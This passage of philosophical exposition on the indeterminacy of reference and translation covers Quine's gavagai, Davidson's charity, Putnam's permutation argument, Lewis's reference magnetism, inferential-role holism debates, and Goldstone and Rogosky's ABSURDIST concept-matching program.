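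Jerry Fodor's 1993 example is harder to handle. The tip of a rabbit's ear is part of a rabbit and also part of an ear, so under manual B "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is true. No English speaker would accept that sentence. Williams considers making the nouns depend on context too, but he would then have to explain why the context cannot change between "rabbit" and "ear", and he leaves this as an unsolved problem.

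Translating the word as "rabbit stage" does better. Evans objected that this translation cannot handle tense, because either a predicate that applies to one stage of a rabbit will apply to all its stages at every time, or "A rabbit was running" can be true when the rabbit no longer exists. Williams thinks a general account of tense avoids both results. On his account, a present stage "was running" if an earlier stage of the same animal was running, even if the present stage is not. Counting also works, because the translation of "same" already treats stages of one animal as one, even though a rabbit that spends Tuesday in a hutch has endlessly many stages that day. Fodor's problem doesn't come up either. A statue and the lump of clay that makes it up can share a stage, but "Something is both a statue and a lump of clay" sounds acceptable.

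Evans's reply therefore seriously weakens the parts reading but barely weakens the stages reading. Adding a causal requirement would not exclude stages, because any rabbit that causes someone to say "gavagai" does so through its stages. A philosopher could instead deny that stages exist. Evans wanted translators to prefer simpler theories and to let words apply to things whose boundaries speakers notice, which favours whole rabbits. But a translation manual based on stages, with the right adjustments, predicts the same remarks, so this preference settles what "gavagai" refers to only if simplicity helps to make an interpretation correct. Quine could deny that it does and still accept the preference as good advice to linguists.

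### Davidson's radical interpretation

Quine's student Donald Davidson changed the linguist's task from translating sentences to stating when they are true. His radical interpreter looks for a theory that implies, for example, that a person who says "Gavagai" speaks truly if and only if there is a rabbit nearby at the time. The theory must cover indefinitely many sentences with a finite number of rules, since speakers can understand sentences they have never heard before. The interpreter's evidence is which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances.

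Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe a circle that the interpreter faces. The interpreter has to know what the speaker believes to work out what a sentence means, but has to know what the sentence means to work out what the speaker believes. Suppose a speaker says "Gavagai" at dusk when the only animal nearby is a cat. The word might cover cats, or the speaker might have mistaken the cat for a rabbit.

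Davidson breaks the circle with the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, and works out meanings on that basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, which concerns how the speaker's beliefs fit together, and correspondence, which concerns how they fit the world. The principle applies to the speaker's beliefs as a whole, so the interpreter can attribute an easily explained mistake, such as one made in poor light, if doing so makes better sense of everything else the speaker says.

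Quine held a milder version of the principle of charity. He thought a linguist should translate a firmly held local belief as "All rabbits are men reincarnate" only if avoiding it would make the translation manual much more complicated. Davidson thought charity was required, because without it we would have no grounds for attributing any beliefs to the speaker. His view is a form of interpretivism, which Chalmers traces through Quine to Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s.

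The principle of charity rules out a careless version of manual B that has the speaker calling an ear and a foot the same part. But it does not favour manual A in the conversation about the two rabbits, because both manuals make all the speaker's answers true and consistent.

### Whether there could be an untranslatable way of thinking

If understanding anyone requires charity, another way of thinking could differ from ours only so much. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argues against the view that some peoples or periods might organise experience so differently that no one could translate between their languages. He treats languages that translate into one another as expressing the same conceptual scheme, so a different scheme would have to be expressed in a language we could not translate.

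Davidson finds the usual examples of untranslatable conceptual schemes unconvincing. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf believed that English could not be matched up with Hopi, an American Indian language, yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. Defenders of untranslatable schemes often talk about different points of view, but points of view can differ only if we can locate them in a shared space. New vocabulary doesn't prove that people have new concepts either. If everyone replaced their words for emotions with names for bodily states, the new words might take over the roles of the old ones.

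Davidson also considers a chain of languages in which we could translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but we could not translate Plutonian into English. But we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian, and if they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them.

A defender could say that conceptual schemes are different ways of organising something they share, such as sensory experience. Davidson calls this division between a scheme and the content it organises the third dogma of empiricism, after the two that Quine attacked. He argues that saying a scheme fits all the evidence is just saying it is true, and that we cannot make sense of truth in a language apart from translation.

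One can object that this makes what counts as a language depend too much on what we can interpret. Davidson agrees that simply stipulating this dependence would be unsatisfactory, and he tries to support it by connecting speech with belief and intention. Even if he succeeds, the argument shows only that every language has at least one interpretation in our terms. A language could still have several, such as the two rabbit manuals, which both translate into English.

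### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson accepted that several theories could fit a speaker equally well and thought this was harmless. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes and defends Davidson's comparison with measurement. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent how much a person values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 represent it just as well. Both sets put the options in the same order with equal gaps between them. The formula 15x − 32 converts the first set into the second, just as 1.8x + 32 converts degrees Celsius into degrees Fahrenheit. Pietroski points out that the lack of a fact about which temperature scale is correct doesn't imply that there is no fact about the temperature.

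The rabbit manuals resemble the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales in some ways. We can convert A's account of the conversation into B's by replacing "rabbit" with "undetached rabbit part" and "is the same one as" with "belongs to the same animal as", and we can reverse the replacements to convert it back. But water's freezing point can be both 0 and 32 because each number has a unit. "'Gavagai' refers to rabbits" and "'Gavagai' refers to undetached rabbit parts" seem to conflict, since an ear is an undetached rabbit part and not a rabbit. To remove the conflict, we would have to give "refers" a unit too, so that it meant "refers according to manual A" or "refers according to manual B". There would then be no answer to what the word refers to apart from a manual. Davidson can accept this because he thinks a theory has to get the truth conditions of whole sentences right and that assigning references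 to words is only a means to that. But it is a large concession for someone who wants to know what makes a concept a concept of rabbits.

The comparison with temperature scales does not work for the indeterminacy of whole sentences. Every true statement in Fahrenheit converts into a true statement in Celsius, but Quine allowed that one manual might translate a sentence into a true English sentence and another might translate it into a false one. He also anticipated a reply like Davidson's, that such manuals are equivalent as wholes and conflict only when we compare their parts. That reply implies that a single sentence may have no meaning apart from a manual, whereas a glass of water has a temperature whichever scale we use.

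Even for reference, the comparison requires a conversion that preserves the truth value of every sentence. Williams doubts that anyone could prove that such a conversion exists for rabbits, rabbit stages and rabbit parts, and the sentence "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" suggests that none exists for parts. Quine later used proxy functions, a form of permutation that systematically replaces each object with another and does preserve every truth value.

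## Swapping what words refer to: Putnam's cats and cherries

Quine built his rabbit-part manual word by word, so any new sentence could be a counterexample. A permutation changes the reference of every word at once, by a single rule, and we can prove beforehand that every sentence will keep its truth value.

Take a language with names, predicates, connectives and quantifiers, and call its ordinary interpretation I. Let h be a function that sends each object in the domain to an object in the domain, never sending two objects to the same one and leaving no object unreached. The rival interpretation J follows two rules:

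- A name that refers to x under I refers to h(x) under J.
- A predicate applies to h(x) under J exactly when it applies to x under I. A relation word such as "chases" holds between h(x) and h(y) under J exactly when it holds between x and y under I.

The proof works up from simple sentences to complex ones:

1. If "Felix is a cat" is true under I, then "Felix" refers to one of the things "cat" applies to. J moves the name and the predicate together, so the sentence stays true. If the sentence is false under I, it stays false, because h sends no other object to the new referent of "Felix".
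2. "Felix is Tom" is true when the two names share a referent. Since h never merges two objects or splits one, they share a referent under J exactly when they do under I.
3. The truth value of a sentence built with "and", "or" or "not" depends only on the truth values of its parts, which have not changed.
4. "Everything is an animal" is true under I when the predicate applies to every object. Since h reaches every object, the predicate then applies to every object under J as well. In general, x fits a description under I exactly when h(x) fits it under J, which covers sentences with several quantifiers.

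Suppose that only three things exist, Felix the cat, Rex the dog and the Moon, and that Rex chases Felix. Let h send Felix to Rex, Rex to the Moon, and the Moon to Felix.

| Expression | Under I | Under J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | Felix |
| "is a cat" | Felix | Rex |
| "is an animal" | Felix and Rex | Rex and the Moon |
| "chases" | Rex to Felix | the Moon to Rex |

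Under J, "Felix is a cat" is about Rex and is true because "cat" now applies to Rex. "The Moon is an animal" is about Felix and is false because "animal" no longer applies to Felix. "Every cat is an animal" and "Rex chases Felix" remain true. Any inference that preserves truth under I also preserves it under J, including both logical inferences and those that depend on what the words mean, such as the step from "cat" to "animal".

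We can rearrange three objects in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, one of which leaves everything in place, so there are five rival interpretations. With ten named objects there would be 3,628,799 rivals. A poorer language has fewer interpretations. If its only non-logical word were "is an animal", exchanging Felix and Rex would make no difference, and there would be just three interpretations, one for each choice of the object that is not an animal.

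The left-and-right example depended on a symmetry in the person's beliefs that a single further belief could remove. These five rivals don't depend on any symmetry, since each of the three names has a different role in the web, and so do "cat" and "animal". Adding more beliefs about the three objects wouldn't rule them out, because J reinterprets the new words the same way as the old ones.

### Putnam's version

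In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam (1981) used permutations to argue against a common view of how words get their referents. On that view, the correct interpretation is the one that satisfies operational and theoretical constraints. Operational constraints connect sentences with experience. For instance, "Electricity is flowing through this wire" should usually be true when a voltmeter's needle moves. Theoretical constraints apply to the accepted sentences as a whole. For instance, an interpretation should make long-accepted sentences true unless this complicates the theory too much. Putnam argued that even if such constraints settled the truth value of every sentence in every possible world, they would not settle what the words refer to.

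The task is harder when we consider other possible worlds. Suppose we let "cat" refer to cherries and "mat" refer to trees. "A cat is on a mat" is still true, since there are cherries on trees. But in a world with cats on mats and no cherries on trees, this reinterpretation would change the sentence from true to false. Putnam therefore defined two properties, being a cat* and being a mat*, whose instances depend on what else is true in the world. "On" keeps its usual meaning.

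| What the world is like | Cats* are | Mats* are | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat* is on a mat*" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true | true |
| Some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false | false |

In the last row, "A cat* is on a mat*" is false, as it should be, because a cherry can't be on a quark. The actual world belongs in the top row, so if "cat" means cat* and "mat" means mat*, "cat" refers to cherries. Yet "A cat is on a mat" still has the right truth value in every possible world.

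A word in a single sentence can often be reinterpreted without changing the circumstances in which the sentence is true. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, point out that "Someone is buying a car" and "Someone is selling a car" are true in the same circumstances, although the verbs differ in meaning. Other sentences, such as "Kim is buying a car", distinguish the verbs. Putnam proved in an appendix that a whole language can be reinterpreted so that no sentence distinguishes the new interpretation from the old one. He chose a permutation of the objects in each possible world and let every predicate apply, in that world, to the images under the permutation of the objects it originally applied to. The proof above then applies to each world separately. The theorem requires only that at least one predicate applies, in some world, to some objects but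 not all, because no permutation can change the empty set or the set of all objects.

Putnam added that counterfactual sentences also keep their truth values on the standard account, which evaluates them by what is true in which worlds, so facts about what would have happened do not exclude the rival interpretations. He also noted that we can choose permutations that leave some objects in place. So even if words for sensations have their meanings independently, as some impure inferentialists believe, we can still permute everything else.

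One objection is that being a cat* is a strange property. A machine could inspect an object and tell whether it is a cat, but to tell whether a cherry is a cat*, it would also need to know about mats and trees elsewhere. Putnam answered that "inspects" and "tells" are words too, and that a permutation reinterprets them so that whenever a machine inspects a cat, it inspects* a cat*. He also denied that only the starred properties depend on other things. If "cat*", "mat*" and similar words were basic, we would have to define "cat" by cases that mention cherries* and trees*, so a person who grew up with the starred words would find our properties strange.

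Putnam also argued that evolution could not have settled what our words refer to. People will not live long if their beliefs like "If I push that button, I will get food" are too often false. But natural selection can favour only the truth of such beliefs, and they are true in the same circumstances on either interpretation.

Putnam's target was metaphysical realism, the view that the world consists of a fixed totality of mind-independent objects and that truth is correspondence to it. He did not conclude that people might be talking about cherries when they say "cat". He first used the argument in 1977, in *Realism and Reason*, against the realist's claim that even a theory with every virtue we could ask for might be false. He held instead that questions about what objects there are, and what words refer to, make sense only within a theory. Quine, by contrast, thought that philosophers should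 care more about the truth of sentences than about reference.

### Thoughts in an inner code

Functional-role theories apply the inferentialist idea to mental states, explaining a state's content by its causal relations to other states, stimuli and behaviour. In *Consciousness and Intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) use Putnam's construction to argue against these theories and for their own, on which content comes from conscious experience. They treat thoughts as sentences in an inner code. On the kind of theory they criticise, thought A causes thought B exactly when A's content entails B's, and these entailments are supposed to determine the contents.

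Mendelovici and Bourget grant that causal relations could determine entailments but deny that entailments determine contents. They choose a possible world and two objects in it, a and b, where some predicate applies to a but not to b. Then they swap a and b in the reference of every name and the extension of every predicate at that world. Every sentence keeps its truth value at every world, so every entailment remains. Repeating the swap with other objects produces interpretations that differ as much as we like. They allow that some thoughts may have slightly indeterminate contents, but find it implausible that contents are this indeterminate.

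In *The Content of Inference*, Kuhn (2024) illustrates this swapping argument with three inner states. One represents that Socrates is human, another that humans are mortal, and together they cause a third, which represents that Socrates is mortal. Suppose the humans* are all the humans except Socrates, plus Odysseus's dog Argos. The states could instead represent that Argos is human*, that humans* are mortal and that Argos is mortal. This inference is just as valid. "Mortal" keeps its ordinary extension, since Socrates and Argos are both mortal.

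The swap doesn't change anything in the thinker's head. Each state has the same causes and effects, and only the contents assigned to it differ. So no amount of information about how the inner states are causally organised could favour human over human*.

How serious this problem is depends on what a thought's content is. If the content is the set of possible worlds in which the thought is true, swapping objects changes the content of the thought's parts but never of the whole thought. An inferentialist who cares only about truth conditions could accept that, as Davidson did. But possible worlds can be swapped too. Suppose there are four, depending on whether it is raining and whether it is windy. If we swap the world that has only rain with the world that has only wind, the inner sentence for rain becomes true in the windy worlds, and the one for wind becomes true in the rainy worlds. "It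 is raining and windy" still entails both, so entailment alone does not determine truth conditions either.

Principles like charity can exclude this rival because it turns a true belief into a false one on a rainy day without wind, but they can't exclude a swap of objects, which never changes a truth value. Mendelovici and Bourget suggest that probabilistic relations between thoughts might be harder to preserve than logical ones, though they doubt that there are objective probabilities connecting arbitrary propositions. Even if there are, their own swap preserves any probabilities assigned to sets of worlds, because each sentence is true in the same worlds as before. By contrast, exchanging two worlds preserves the probabilities only if the worlds are equally probable.

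### Only the number of things

Kuhn draws the stronger conclusion that, for non-logical vocabulary, inference fixes at most the size of the domain. The function h can also map one domain to another, for example by pairing Felix, Rex and the Moon with the numbers 1, 2 and 3. "Felix" then refers to 1, "cat" applies to 1, "animal" applies to 1 and 2, and "chases" relates 2 to 1. The same proof still works, so the person's thoughts about animals could be about numbers. Tim Button and Sean Walsh call this a push-through construction.

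Words for functions need an extra step. Kuhn's example is a function that gives the thing a person is looking at. Suppose Socrates is looking at Argos, and we swap the two. To find the new function's value for Argos, we undo the swap to get Socrates, find what Socrates is looking at, which is Argos, and swap again to get Socrates. Quantifying over properties as well as objects does not rule out such swaps, because the swap also maps each set of objects to the set of their counterparts.

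Kuhn also says that two inferential systems with domains of the same size can exchange their contents. This is somewhat too strong, because although the push-through lets the words of one system refer to objects in the other's domain, the other system may have no word for the collection of objects that "animal" then applies to.

The size of the domain is an exception because a person can express it with logical words alone. "There are exactly three things" needs only quantifiers, connectives and identity, so no interpretation with four objects makes it true. Some infinite collections are larger than others, though, and a theorem of Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem shows that sentences that quantify only over objects can't determine which infinite size a domain has. All of this assumes that the logical words have their usual meanings, which rules of inference alone don't guarantee.

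The mathematician Max Newman had reached a similar conclusion in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we know the qualities of our own experiences, but only the structure of the physical events that cause them. Suppose we claim to know that some relation holds between one event and a second, and between the second and a third, but between no other pairs. Any three things can be related in this way, because logicians count any set of ordered pairs as a relation. For a teapot, a comet and a sneeze, the pairs teapot–comet and comet–sneeze are enough. So the claim tells us only that there are at least three things. Russell agreed in a letter to Newman that he had not meant to say that we know nothing else about the physical world. He had assumed that physical events could be next to experiences in space and time, which is a specific relation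 and not just any set of pairs.

In Russell's case we know the structure and ask whether there is a relation that has it, while in Putnam's case we have the words and ask what they refer to. We can answer both questions with the same list of pairs. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) therefore credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument, apart from some mathematical detail.

Lewis explains why the result would be a disaster for any theory that relies on description alone. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever did certain things, or introduce "Jack the Ripper" and "Jill the Slasher" together for a pair of murderers. This works because the other words in the detective's theory already refer to something. If we tried to introduce every word in the language this way, any consistent theory would come out true in any world with enough things in it. We could be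 wrong about almost nothing except how many things there are. Pure inferentialism faces the same difficulty if it requires only that the correct interpretation make the web come out true.

### Whether a causal constraint is "just more theory"

An obvious response is that cherries do not usually cause people to say "cat". If a word can refer only to things with the right kind of causal connection to its use, the cherry interpretation is wrong. In *Models and Reality* (1980), Putnam replied that adding a causal theory of reference to the language of science "is just adding more theory".

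Putnam replies that "causes" can be reinterpreted too. Suppose h swaps cats with some of the world's cherries and leaves spoken words unchanged. Under J, "causes" holds between a cherry and an utterance exactly when the corresponding cat causes that utterance. "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" therefore remains true under J, as does every other sentence in the causal theory, so writing the theory down rules out none of the rival interpretations.

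Lewis answered that a correct interpretation must conform to the causal theory, and that making the theory's sentences true is not enough. Putnam treats the theory as one more sentence in the thinker's web, but the causal theorist adds it to L, the list of constraints that an interpretation has to satisfy. J makes the sentence about causes true but violates the constraint, because cherries do not cause people to say "cat".

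Lewis admitted that this answer can't win the debate. A challenger can always ask what the word "causes" refers to in the statement of the constraint, and can ask the same about the words in the next answer. But he argued that a person can give a correct account of reference in words that refer because of the constraint it describes. He thought Putnam's rejoinder is tempting because people wrongly assume that they decide how their language works, and so must have made the correct theory of reference true by stipulation. If they had, the constraint really would be one more thing they say or think.

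Putnam had another complaint, which this doesn't fully answer. Let R be the causal relation that is supposed to be reference. If operational and theoretical constraints determine what "R" refers to, then its reference is as indeterminate as that of "cat". If nothing determines it, then it is a brute fact that R, rather than one of infinitely many other relations, is reference, and Putnam calls that a magical theory of reference. He also doubted that causation alone determines what a word refers to. Textbooks are probably the main cause of his beliefs about electrons, but "electron" doesn't refer to textbooks. The causal theorist has to say which kind of causal chain counts, and can't do so by appealing to what speakers intend, since intending to refer to something requires being able to refer to it.

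Lewis is right that a constraint differs from a sentence about it. Putnam can fairly ask why a particular relation is reference, but failing to answer him would not show that the rival interpretations are correct. The causal constraint would rule out interpretations on which "cat" refers to cherries, but it does so through causal relations between words and animals. Relations among the speaker's own states, causal or otherwise, do not rule out any of the rivals.

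### Natural properties and reference magnetism

Lewis looked for the missing constraint in the things that words refer to. Most classes are miscellaneous, but a few have members that are alike in nature, and on his view these classes are more eligible as referents. He had begun to develop this idea in 1983 and credited the suggestion to G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists but was not one himself. Philosophers later called the view reference magnetism.

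Lewis thought that eligibility comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The class of Nelson Goodman's "grue" things, which are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, is less eligible still. Lewis thought that physics discovers the most natural properties, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions linking them to these. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between the eligibility of the referents and the truth of what people say. This is why "cat" doesn't refer to something in particle physics, even though the properties there are more natural than being a cat.

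Cherries form about as natural a class as cats do, so ruling out Putnam's rival in the actual world requires looking at more words than "cat". If h exchanges cats with cherries and leaves everything else in place, "animal" has to apply to dogs, horses and cherries but not to cats, and "fruit" has to apply to apples and cats. The interpretation as a whole is therefore very unnatural, even though the class it assigns to "cat" is fairly natural. Putnam could answer that "natural" can also be reinterpreted, and Lewis would again distinguish conforming to a constraint from making a statement of it true.

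The proposal helps less when the rivals are about equally natural. Lewis conceded that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. The proposal doesn't help with the person who has a few beliefs about left and right, because neither direction is more natural than the other.

Mendelovici and Bourget object that it is unclear why natural kinds should constrain interpretation in this way, and that a theory with this constraint is no longer a purely functional-role theory. Lewis argued that we should believe in natural properties because physicists claim to discover them and physicalists should accept that claim. This supports the view that some properties are special, but we need a further argument to show that words tend to refer to those properties.

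In 1997, Bas van Fraassen argued that we can escape the paradox without postulating natural classes. His solution is that English speakers can't coherently say of their own words, "Perhaps 'cat' doesn't refer to cats", because their word "cat" refers to whatever they call a cat. Putnam had already discussed a similar answer in a footnote about a case suggested by Robert Nozick. Suppose women use "cat" to mean cat*, men use it to mean cat, and all their other words differ to match. Anyone asked what "cat" refers to will still answer "cats". Putnam thought this was little comfort, because it leaves open whether what one person calls a cat is what another calls a cat*. The answer may free speakers from doubt about their own words, but it doesn't explain what makes an interpretation of someone else correct.

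### Making the roles themselves the contents

Kuhn accepts that the swapping argument is valid but rejects its assumption that contents are conditions of truth or satisfaction built from objects and sets of objects. The argument shows that inference doesn't determine these conditions. If contents are instead inferential roles, there is no further content to swap.

Kuhn takes this route mainly because the alternative seems unbelievable. If the swapping argument succeeds, he thinks, inferential roles contribute nothing to content beyond logic, even when combined with external grounding. He imagines a chess computer whose inputs and outputs someone has translated so that it plays tic-tac-toe, which is possible because chess has far more positions. He finds it implausible that the state corresponding to the queen would then represent only something in tic-tac-toe. He also imagines a Martian anthropologist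 learning a human language. The Martian would have to learn many of the rules for using words before working out what any of them refer to, since even learning an object's name by pointing at it requires some grasp of how pointing works.

Kuhn uses intuitionistic type theory, a formal system for mathematics, to show that a semantics of this kind is coherent. In this system, a proof makes a mathematical statement true, and the proof is itself an expression constructed by the system's rules. The meaning of "natural number" comes from rules for constructing and recognising natural numbers, so the language doesn't need to be mapped to outside objects. The system also distinguishes contents that are hard to tell apart by their truth conditions. "The angles of a triangle add up to 180°" and "four minus four isn't four" are both true in all possible worlds, but their proofs are quite different.

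This proposal has several drawbacks. In type theory, we can't generally assert that either a statement or its negation is true, since we may be unable to prove either one. Applied to everything, the approach suggests there are no facts that inference and evidence can't reach, a form of idealism that Kuhn finds attractive but many philosophers don't. To avoid holism, Kuhn also has to say which inferences constitute a concept, and Quine had argued that we can't separate these from the rest. Kuhn proposes defining complex concepts in terms of observational or primitive ones, but Chalmers, whose account of concepts Kuhn otherwise likes, notes that philosophers have almost never produced a definition of an ordinary concept that has no counterexamples.

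The chess computer example also supports less than Kuhn needs. The computer's inner organisation is too complex to be only about tic-tac-toe, but it would suit any game with the same structure as chess. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has the same structure as a game in which two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If we write the numbers in a three-by-three magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, each move in one game corresponds to a move in the other, so a program that plays one can play the other without any internal change.

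Kuhn could say that the program's states have a single content that suits both games. This is believable for games, but harder to believe for thoughts about Felix, Rex and the Moon. If only relations among inner states count, a person's thoughts about those three things have the same contents as someone else's thoughts about 1, 2 and 3, provided they are connected in the same way. Kuhn can distinguish the two people's thoughts with long-armed roles, such as a readiness to apply "cat" on seeing a cat, but then relations among concepts are no longer enough to determine content.

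## Matching two people's concepts by their relations alone

If the content of a concept is its inferential role, then two people share a concept only if it has the same role for both of them, which is rare. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) gives the example of Joan, who believes that mushrooms grow from spores, and John, who believes that they grow from seeds. Joan infers "It grew from a spore" from "It is a mushroom", but John does not. If every inference contributes to content, they have different concepts of a mushroom. Their concepts of spores and seeds then differ too, because those are linked to "mushroom", and so do the other concepts connected to these.

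Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this objection in a 1992 book on holism. If holism is true, they wrote, it may turn out that at most one of us ever has thoughts about red. Joan and John could not disagree about mushrooms, since nothing John said would deny anything Joan believes. Salis (2015), in *Counterfactually robust inferences, modally ruled out inferences, and semantic holism*, lists related problems. A person's concepts would change whenever their beliefs did. A child could not learn a first concept, because its role would consist of links to concepts the child does not have yet. We could not explain Jimmy's behavior by saying he is thirsty if his concept of thirst differed from ours.

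An inferentialist can avoid these results by counting only some inferences, such as the analytic ones. But Quine argued that the inferences people accept depend both on what they mean by their words and on what they believe about the world, and that there is no principled way to separate the two. In *Brandom's Burdens* (2001), Fodor and Lepore add that an inferentialist could not use the distinction even if it existed. An analytic inference is good because of what its words mean, so explaining meaning by analytic inferences would be circular. Purely logical inferences avoid this circularity, but they are the same for "That's a cat" and "That's a mat".

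### Brandom's answers

Brandom's *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges* (2007) discusses two ways of saying which inferences count toward a concept's content. One comes from Sellars, who privileged inferences that would still hold if things were different. If the coin in my pocket is copper, it will melt at 1,083.4 °C, and so would any other coin if it were copper. If all the coins in my pocket happen to be copper, I can also infer that a coin is copper from its being in my pocket, but that inference would fail if I put a nickel there. So only the first inference belongs to the concept of copper. People reason differently with the two kinds of inference, which gives Sellars an answer to Quine's demand for a difference that shows up in practice.

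Brandom accepts that, on this view, discovering a new law of nature changes our concepts. In *Brandom Beleaguered*, Fodor and Lepore (2007) reply that whoever discovered the specific gravity of water discovered something about water, not about something else. They also object that the test counts too much as part of a concept. We can say that a train due at 6:00 would have arrived by now if it had been on time, but the timetable isn't part of anyone's concept of a train.

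Even without these objections, the test would not help Joan and John, because each of them thinks their own inference would hold for any mushroom. Salis uses the test only to remove accidental inferences, which makes the roles smaller. He adds that an ordinary speaker needs to master only a few of the inferences in a role, while experts master many more. This makes it easier for Joan and John each to have a concept of mushrooms, but it does not explain what makes their concepts the same if they have mastered different inferences.

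Brandom counts all inferences and explains communication in some other way. Whiting notes in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription* that this is unusual, since most defenders and critics of inferential-role theories agree that the theories need a privileged class of inferences but disagree about whether one exists. Brandom treats understanding as an ability to move between another person's point of view and one's own. Suppose a hunter mistakes a horse for a deer and says "That's a deer." A companion who understands the remark can predict that the hunter will try to shoot the animal, and also that the hunter will hit a horse. Brandom compares the content they share to a dance by Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers, which is a single dance although the partners make different steps.

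Brandom also holds that concepts are norms. A person who calls something copper is committed to its melting at 1,083.4 °C, even if they have never heard of melting points. Likewise, Joan and John can bind themselves to the same standard when they say "mushroom". Fodor and Lepore answer that people who disagree about an inference also disagree about what the norms permit, so the question of which inferences count becomes one of which norms count. Brandom can reply that the norm includes whatever really follows, given the facts about mushrooms. This gives Joan and John a shared concept, but it relies on facts that need not be in either person's web.

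### Whether similar roles are enough

Holists could instead say, as Block does, that two people's concepts need only be similar. Fodor argued in a 1998 book that this does not work. Suppose that you and I agree about most things to do with George Washington and disagree about a few. Our concepts of him are then similar because we share many beliefs. If those shared beliefs are literally the same, some of our contents are identical, and the appeal to similarity was supposed to avoid the need for identical contents. If the beliefs are only similar, we have explained similarity of content in terms of similarity of content.

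Brandom replies that people can at least share words, considered as sounds. The physicist Ernest Rutherford thought that electrons orbit the nucleus, and Brandom does not. Yet both will say "electron" when they see lightning, go from "electron" to "charge", and keep away from a bare wire if they think a large current is flowing through it. We can describe these habits without saying what the words mean, and then look for a mapping from one man's sounds to the other's that preserves as many of the habits as possible. They understand each other better when the mapping preserves more of them.

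Fodor and Lepore object that this doesn't help if Rutherford is speaking Latin. They also say that applying a word to lightning takes more than making a sound when lightning flashes, so Brandom's description already relies on meaning. They conclude that similarity of meaning needs explaining as much as identity of meaning does.

The second point is serious, but I think the Latin objection is weak. A mapping that preserves structure can pair different sounds, if someone can find it from the structure alone. The psychologists Goldstone and Rogosky wrote a program to test whether this is possible.

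### How ABSURDIST compares two webs

The program is called ABSURDIST, for "Aligning Between Systems Using Relations Derived Inside Systems for Translation". Its input is two tables of distances, one for each person. Each entry is the dissimilarity between two of that person's concepts. The program gets no names or descriptions of the concepts and no other information about how they are related.

For every concept *a* of Joan's and every concept *x* of John's, the program keeps a score C(a, x) between 0 and 1, which says how strongly it pairs them. All the scores start near 0.5, with small random differences. In each round, the program calculates two quantities for each pair:

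- **Support**, R(a, x), is high if *a* is related to Joan's other concepts as *x* is related to John's. The program takes every other concept *b* of Joan's and *y* of John's and computes e^(−|d(a, b) − d(x, y)|), where *d* is distance. This is 1 if the two distances are equal and close to 0 if they are very different. It multiplies the result by C(b, y), so that a comparison counts for more if *b* and *y* already seem to match. Then it adds up the products and divides by one less than the number of concepts in the smaller system.
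- **Competition**, K(a, x), is the average score of the pairs that match *a* with something other than *x*, or *x* with something other than *a*.

The program then computes N = 0.4R − 0.6K. If N is positive, the score rises by N × (1 − C). If N is negative, the score falls by |N| × C. After 4,000 rounds, any pair with a score above 0.55 counts as a match.

Goldstone and Rogosky suggest that a bilingual person could rate how similar some animals are, using English words and German words separately. Suppose the ratings for three animals are as follows:

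| English pair | Distance | German pair | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat, lion | 3 | Katze, Löwe | 3 |
| lion, shark | 5 | Löwe, Hai | 5 |
| cat, shark | 7 | Katze, Hai | 7 |

Let all nine scores start at exactly 0.5. "Cat" has distances 3 and 7, and so does "Katze". Comparing each distance for "cat" with each distance for "Katze" gives 1 + 1 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 2.04, so the support for this pair is 2.04 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.51. "Löwe" has distances 3 and 5, and the same calculation gives a support of 0.32 for "cat" and "Löwe". The competition is 0.5 for both pairs, so N is about −0.10 for the correct pair and −0.17 for the wrong one, and their scores fall to 0.45 and 0.41.

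At first every score falls, but the three correct ones fall more slowly than the six wrong ones. The correct scores therefore face less competition, and each correct pair also supports the other two. By the fifth round the three correct scores are rising, while the wrong ones continue to fall towards 0.

### Larger webs and a single hint

To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky placed points at random in a two-dimensional space to represent one person's concepts. They copied the points to represent the other person's concepts, then moved each copy slightly to add noise. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of amount of noise and number of concepts, and counted a trial as a success only if the program matched every concept correctly.

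When the noise was 0.3%, the program succeeded in fewer than half the trials with three concepts, but in 74% of those with five and 92% of those with fifteen. Larger systems have more ways to mismatch concepts, but they also give each concept more distances, which makes it easier to tell apart from the others. With twice as much noise, larger systems no longer had a higher success rate. The program succeeded in 23% of trials with three concepts, where guessing would succeed in 17%, and in 17% of trials with fifteen concepts, where guessing would succeed less than once in a trillion trials.

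A little outside help made the matching much more accurate. With fifteen concepts and 0.6% noise, the program matched 31% of individual concepts correctly. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave one correct pair a starting score of 1. If this had helped only that pair, accuracy could have risen to at most (0.31 × 14 + 1) ÷ 15 = 35.6%. It rose far more because the pair supported other correct pairs, which in turn supported others. In another test, the program could also compare the positions of the points directly, as if the two people could see that their concepts applied to things of the same size and brightness. Relations alone worked better than positions alone, but a mixture worked best. Goldstone and Rogosky conclude that the conceptual web account and external grounding strengthen each other.

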